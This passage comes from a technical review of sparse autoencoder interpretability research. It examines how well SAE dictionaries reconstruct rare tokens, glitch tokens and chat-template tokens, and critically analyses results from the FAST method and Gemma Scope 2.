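When Delisle and Tan tested a middle layer of the same Qwen model, outliers supplied nearly all the variance. A score of only 71.9% therefore suggests that Koriagin and colleagues excluded outliers, averaged differently or used a dictionary that reconstructs outliers badly, but they don't say how they treated high-norm tokens. If they included these tokens, part of the gap between languages could come from differences in how many outliers each kind of text produces. Either way, the drop in loss on Russian shows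 that a large part of the failure is real.

### Training on rare material

Researchers at Anthropic estimated that a dictionary may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from this estimate in *Decoding Dark Matter*, an earlier attempt at the same problem. Rather than enlarging the dictionary, they made specialized SAEs by training general ones further on text about a single subject.

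For physics, Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText. They fine-tuned a 16,384-feature dictionary for the original Gemma 2B on this text, and fine-tuned another copy on all of OpenWebText for comparison. On 4.8 million tokens of unseen physics papers, the specialized dictionary gave lower spliced perplexity at the same sparsity. It also did better on physics questions in a different format, so it had learned more than the papers' style.

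Muhamed and colleagues then listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output, and counted how many tokens from the physics papers appeared in at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This shows that the dictionary has features related to those tokens, but not how well it reconstructs their activations.

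They also changed how the loss weights its errors. The ordinary loss averages the losses $L_i$ of the $N$ examples in a batch. The tilted loss is

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{tL_i}\right)$$

and a large $t$ pushes it toward the worst loss in the batch. With four losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3. At $t = 1$ the tilted loss is about 7.6, and the fourth example gets 99.9% of the weight in the next training step instead of 25%.

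In TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss lowered both the error on rare tokens and its spread, but slightly raised the average error. Muhamed and colleagues changed only the loss, so this is some of the best evidence that the usual loss partly causes poor results on rare tokens. However, the dictionary had just 64 features, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at a realistic size.

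Tilting could also backfire in models with massive activations. The worst-reconstructed token in a batch would often be a sink, so training would concentrate on sinks rather than on rare words. Removing or rescaling the outliers first should avoid this.

Muhamed and colleagues' most quoted result concerns a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. After they removed gender-related features, accuracy on the worst-off group was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialized ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly closed the gap (89.0% against 89.5%). The specialized dictionaries evidently made it easier to remove gender information, but the experiment doesn't measure error on rare words.

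### Glitch tokens, scripts and code

Some tokens are so rare in a language model's training data that the model barely learns them. This can happen when a string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the training data. *GlitchMiner* (2024) and related work call these glitch tokens, and the best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *GlitchMiner* lists their typical signs as including unusually short embedding vectors and repetitive or unrelated output when they appear in a prompt.

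*GlitchProber* (2024) compared 6,425 prompts containing glitch tokens with the same number of normal prompts in Llama 2. Attention patterns differed in some heads, and the MLP activations for glitch tokens were widely scattered, while those for normal tokens formed a dense cluster. A dictionary that has learned the dense cluster would probably reconstruct the scattered vectors poorly, but this is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a reconstruction score for glitch tokens.

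Evidence on writing systems is only slightly better. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that romanizing text in a non-Latin script activates a largely different set of features. So features depend on script, but a dictionary could use different features for two scripts and reconstruct both equally well.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.136 on English and 0.798 on Chinese for one spatial reasoning task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The SAEs were trained on about 2,000 task examples in each language, so Chinese was not rare in their training data. The reported variance explained, 99.96% for English and 99.65% for Chinese, is also suspiciously close to what outliers alone can produce in this model family. The sixfold difference in error may therefore be a poor measure of how well the SAEs reconstruct ordinary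 words in either language.

Almost no one has measured this effect on code. Lieberum and colleagues comment only on the best and worst parts of the Pile, and Koriagin and colleagues didn't include code among their domains. Code has many tokens that are rare in prose, such as long runs of spaces and fragments of variable names, so a dictionary trained on web pages could well reconstruct it poorly.

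### Rare tokens in the average

The usual rules for excluding outliers leave rare words in training, replacement and averaging. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), for instance, drops tokens whose squared norm is more than 20 times the median squared norm (about 4.5 times the median norm), because its SAEs reconstruct them badly. In Qwen3-8B, the rule removes the first token and sometimes one more, which in text from the Pile is usually a digit.

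The error on rare tokens is hard to see in the average. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the 40,000 tokens beyond rank 10,000 would make up about 14% of the text. Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 40% on those tokens and 20% on the rest, and that variance is equal across tokens. The published FVU would be 22.8%. Using slightly fewer active features could also raise FVU from 20% to 22.8%, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the error doubles on four fifths of the vocabulary.

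Even a large test set of ordinary text contains few examples of each rare word. Gemma Scope's evaluation used about 2.1 million tokens, so a one-in-a-million word would appear about twice. To measure the error properly, a researcher would have to choose words from several frequency bands, place each in many different sentences, and report for each band the FVU and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in.

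The measured loss increase from splicing should include later mentions of the word. If a prompt introduces an unusual name that the model has to repeat later, a poor reconstruction at the first mention can make the model copy the wrong name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that models are already worse at such copying when the token is rare, so the test would have to compare the loss in each band with the unmodified model's loss on the same words.

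## Chat template tokens in instruction-tuned models

A chat template is the fixed format that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, and who is speaking. Its markers are tokens reserved for this purpose, so they hardly ever appear on web pages. They are therefore rare in a dictionary's training text, even though they appear in every prompt that people study. Role names such as "user" are ordinary words, but the template puts them in an unusual position.

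### One question in Qwen2.5's template

When someone asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the seven-token question "What is the capital of France?", the chat template first adds a system turn consisting of an opening marker, the word "system", a line break, a default instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."), an end marker and another line break. The user's turn has the same structure. The template then adds a third opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break, after which the model writes its answer.

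| Kind of token | Number |
|---|---|
| Opening markers | 3 |
| Role names | 3 |
| Line breaks | 5 |
| End markers | 2 |
| Default instruction | 16 |
| The user's question | 7 |

Of the 36 tokens, 13 are template formatting, and 29 are the same whatever the user asks. Because Qwen has no BOS token, the first opening marker sits at position zero, where the main attention sink usually is. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last line break, so a reconstruction error there can change the answer directly. A norm filter would probably drop the first marker from training and keep the last line break.

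### FAST and its two baselines

*Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training), a method for training sparse autoencoders on chat models. The usual method joins documents into one long stream and cuts it into blocks, which were 2,048 tokens long in this paper. A block can start in the middle of a conversation, and its tokens can attend to an unrelated earlier conversation. FAST instead puts each conversation into the chat template and runs it through the model separately.

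Both baselines use blocks of text, one from the Pile and the other from the same chat datasets as FAST. Li and colleagues trained every SAE on about 41 million tokens. They don't make clear whether the chat blocks include the template's markers, which matters a great deal for any comparison on those markers.

For layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an SAE with an L1 penalty, the 2025 abstract reports a "mean squared error" of 0.6468 with FAST, 5.1985 with Pile blocks and 1.5096 with chat blocks. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Breaking the Block*, calls the first figure "log-scaled", and the full results show that all three are base-2 logarithms of the error on special tokens alone. Without the logarithm, the errors are about 1.57, 36.7 and 2.85. The error is about 23 times as high with Pile blocks as with FAST, and about 1.8 times as high with chat blocks.

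For Qwen, Li and colleagues count the opening marker, the end marker, "user" and "assistant" as special tokens. Their error formula, before they take the logarithm, is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{j=1}^{L_i}\frac{\|x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}\|^2}{H}$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $L_i$ the length of conversation $i$ and $H$ the number of coordinates. The formula doesn't divide by the variance, so the result isn't an FVU, and errors from different models or layers aren't comparable. Every conversation has the same weight, which means that a token counts for more in a short conversation than in a long one.

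Li and colleagues also don't report the average number of active features. They used the same sparsity penalty for all three methods, but that doesn't guarantee the same sparsity, so some of FAST's advantage could come from more active features.

### Special tokens against all tokens

The next table lists errors for four models, converted back from a log scale. All these SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty and have eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

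| Model and layer | Special tokens: Pile blocks | Chat blocks | FAST | All tokens: Pile blocks | Chat blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | 36.7 | 2.85 | 1.57 | 4.01 | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 18 | 8.14 | 2.28 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 14 | 11.7 | 7.76 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

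FAST has the lowest error on special tokens in every row, by a wide margin in the smaller Qwen models. Over all tokens, its error is 6% to 10% lower than with chat blocks in three models and 15% higher in Qwen2.5-3B. Its error on ordinary tokens must be higher in that model, since its error on special tokens is lower.

The JumpReLU SAEs from the same experiments reveal how concentrated the error can be. If special tokens have a share $f$ of the total weight, then

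$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{all}} = f\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{special}} + (1-f)\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{other}}$$

so the error on special tokens can be at most $1/f$ times the error on all tokens. It reaches that limit only if the other tokens have no error at all. Li and colleagues trained 16 JumpReLU SAEs on blocks at two layers each of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all 16, the error on special tokens is 93 to 94 times the error on all tokens. Such a constant ratio is very hard to explain unless it is the limit itself. Special tokens would then have about 1.1% of the weight and account for practically all the error.

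If special tokens also have a 1.1% weight for the 7B SAEs behind the headline figures, they contribute about 0.39 of the total error of 4.01 with Pile blocks and account for only about a quarter of FAST's advantage across all tokens. The rest would come from ordinary tokens, probably because the Pile contains little text that resembles a conversation.

### Could the first marker explain the gap?

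Most of the special-token error might come from one token. A conversation with one question and one answer contains eight tokens that Li and colleagues count as special, and the first of them is at position zero. If all the extra error with Pile blocks fell on that token, its error vector would be about 1,000 units long. Delisle and Tan's measurements imply that outliers in the base version of this model lie roughly 15,000 units from ordinary tokens, so a relative error of 7% on that one token would be enough to produce the 23-fold gap.

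FAST also trains on more examples of this token. Its training data contain a position zero for every conversation, and nearly all the conversations are shorter than a 2,048-token block. The blocks contain only one position zero each, or about 20,000 in total.

Llama's template begins with a separate start token, which Li and colleagues don't count as special, so the special-token average should miss the main sink. The error with Pile blocks is about 3 times FAST's in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15 to 28 times in the three Qwen models. This fits the explanation well, though the models differ in many other ways.

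The evidence from individual features is more mixed. With FAST, one feature in Qwen2.5-1.5B has an average peak strength above 400 on both the opening marker and "user", while no feature averages more than 2.3 on "assistant". A feature that represented the structure of a conversation would probably respond to both role names, whereas a feature for high-norm tokens near the start of the text could easily respond to only one. But Llama-3.2-3B has a similar feature that responds to the marker before each role name, which isn't the first token. Li and colleagues report neither activation norms nor separate errors for the first marker and later ones, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

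Their own explanation is that unrelated conversations in a block add noise to training. To test it, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation and measured the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio (the squared length of the average gradient divided by its variance). The ratio fell in both models. But the added text also moves the first marker away from position zero, so the test changes two things. The test also doesn't measure reconstruction error.

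Shorter contexts don't seem to explain FAST's advantage. When Li and colleagues limited FAST to 2,048 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, its special-token error was still about 6 times lower than with chat blocks.

### Lower error, larger change in predictions

Li and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far the JumpReLU reconstructions shift the model's predictions, averaging it over all tokens and separately over special tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B, the KL results agree with the reconstruction scores. For the larger SAEs, KL on special tokens is 0.167 with Pile blocks, 0.111 with chat blocks and 0.001 with FAST.

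In Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the headline, the order is reversed:

| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | Pile blocks | Chat blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on special tokens | 0.58 | 0.083 | 0.0023 |
| KL on special tokens | 0.00034 | 0.00003 | 0.0015 |
| KL on all tokens | 0.00037 | 0.00026 | 0.00044 |

FAST's squared error on special tokens is 37 times lower than with chat blocks, but its KL on those tokens is about 50 times higher. All the divergences are tiny, so none of these dictionaries would noticeably change the model's answers when spliced in at this layer. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a dictionary for chat prompts by its squared error on template tokens. The reversal may occur because most of the error with blocks lies along the sink's very large component, where normalization makes it almost harmless.

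The KL results cover only JumpReLU SAEs, which have far lower errors than the SAEs with an L1 penalty. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, FAST's error over all tokens is about 1,500 times lower with JumpReLU. Without the number of active features, we can't tell how much sparsity was lost to get this accuracy.

### Changing the features of template tokens

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether features found on template tokens affect the model's answers. They ran 1,000 conversations through their SAEs and, for each special token, picked the feature with the highest average peak strength. They then added that feature's decoder direction, scaled by factors from 0 to 200, while the model answered ten other questions.

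The best answers reportedly came from moderate strengths. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengths of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the question, gave more detailed and better organized answers. When asked how a hammer differs from a magnet, the unmodified model wrote a single paragraph. At strength 100, the model explained each object separately and added a numbered comparison. Above the useful range, the model invented facts, switched languages or repeated itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the useful range ended at about 25.

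Li and colleagues suggest that these features encode "meta-cognitive" aspects of reasoning. This is a big claim to rest on ten questions, only three of which they discuss in detail. They describe the answers but don't score them or have them rated blind, and many of the improvements are longer, more structured answers. They also don't test adding a random vector of the same length, which might produce some of the same changes. The Qwen feature they used is the strongest one on both the opening marker and "user", so it could be a feature for high-norm tokens. Adding it might change the answers by disturbing attention, even if it has no special connection to reasoning.

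The experiment gives one reason to keep template tokens in training. A dictionary that has never seen them is unlikely to learn features specific to them, so a researcher using it would have no such feature to test. Like Qwen-Scope's steering, though, the experiment doesn't show how much harm reconstructing these tokens badly does. The KL results are much better evidence of that.

### Gemma Scope 2 and other dictionaries for chat models

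For each Gemma 3 chat model, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base model's dictionaries on chat data instead of training new ones from scratch. This speeds up training and makes it easier to compare a feature before and after instruction tuning. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the corresponding Gemma model write the replies, so the dictionaries learn from text that the model itself produces.

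They justify this with earlier DeepMind experiments in which dictionaries carried over well between base and chat models. But the dictionaries failed on a few high-norm tokens, under 1% of the total, and didn't carry over at all in the first-generation Gemma 2B. A short fine-tuning run repaired the high-norm failure in Mistral-7B, but the test used ordinary text from the Pile, so it didn't cover template tokens.

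The published description of Gemma Scope 2 doesn't fill this gap. McDougall and colleagues don't report reconstruction error for role names or turn markers, or say whether fine-tuning included them. They may have skipped the fixed opening of the user's turn, as in the first Gemma Scope release. Unless they note otherwise, their evaluations use pretraining text rather than conversations. Their circuit-tracing example for a chat model also uses plain text, "The National Data Authority (N", without a chat template.

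Some researchers apply a base model's dictionary to conversations without fine-tuning the dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's base model with text from its pretraining data, then applied to chat conversations with post-trained versions of the model. This setup resembles the Pile-block baseline, which had the highest special-token error in all four models in the table above. But the GPT-4o dictionary was trained on 136 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as that baseline, so its special-token error may differ in size. A direct test would compare the dictionary's error on the first marker, later markers and role names with its error on the words of the conversation.
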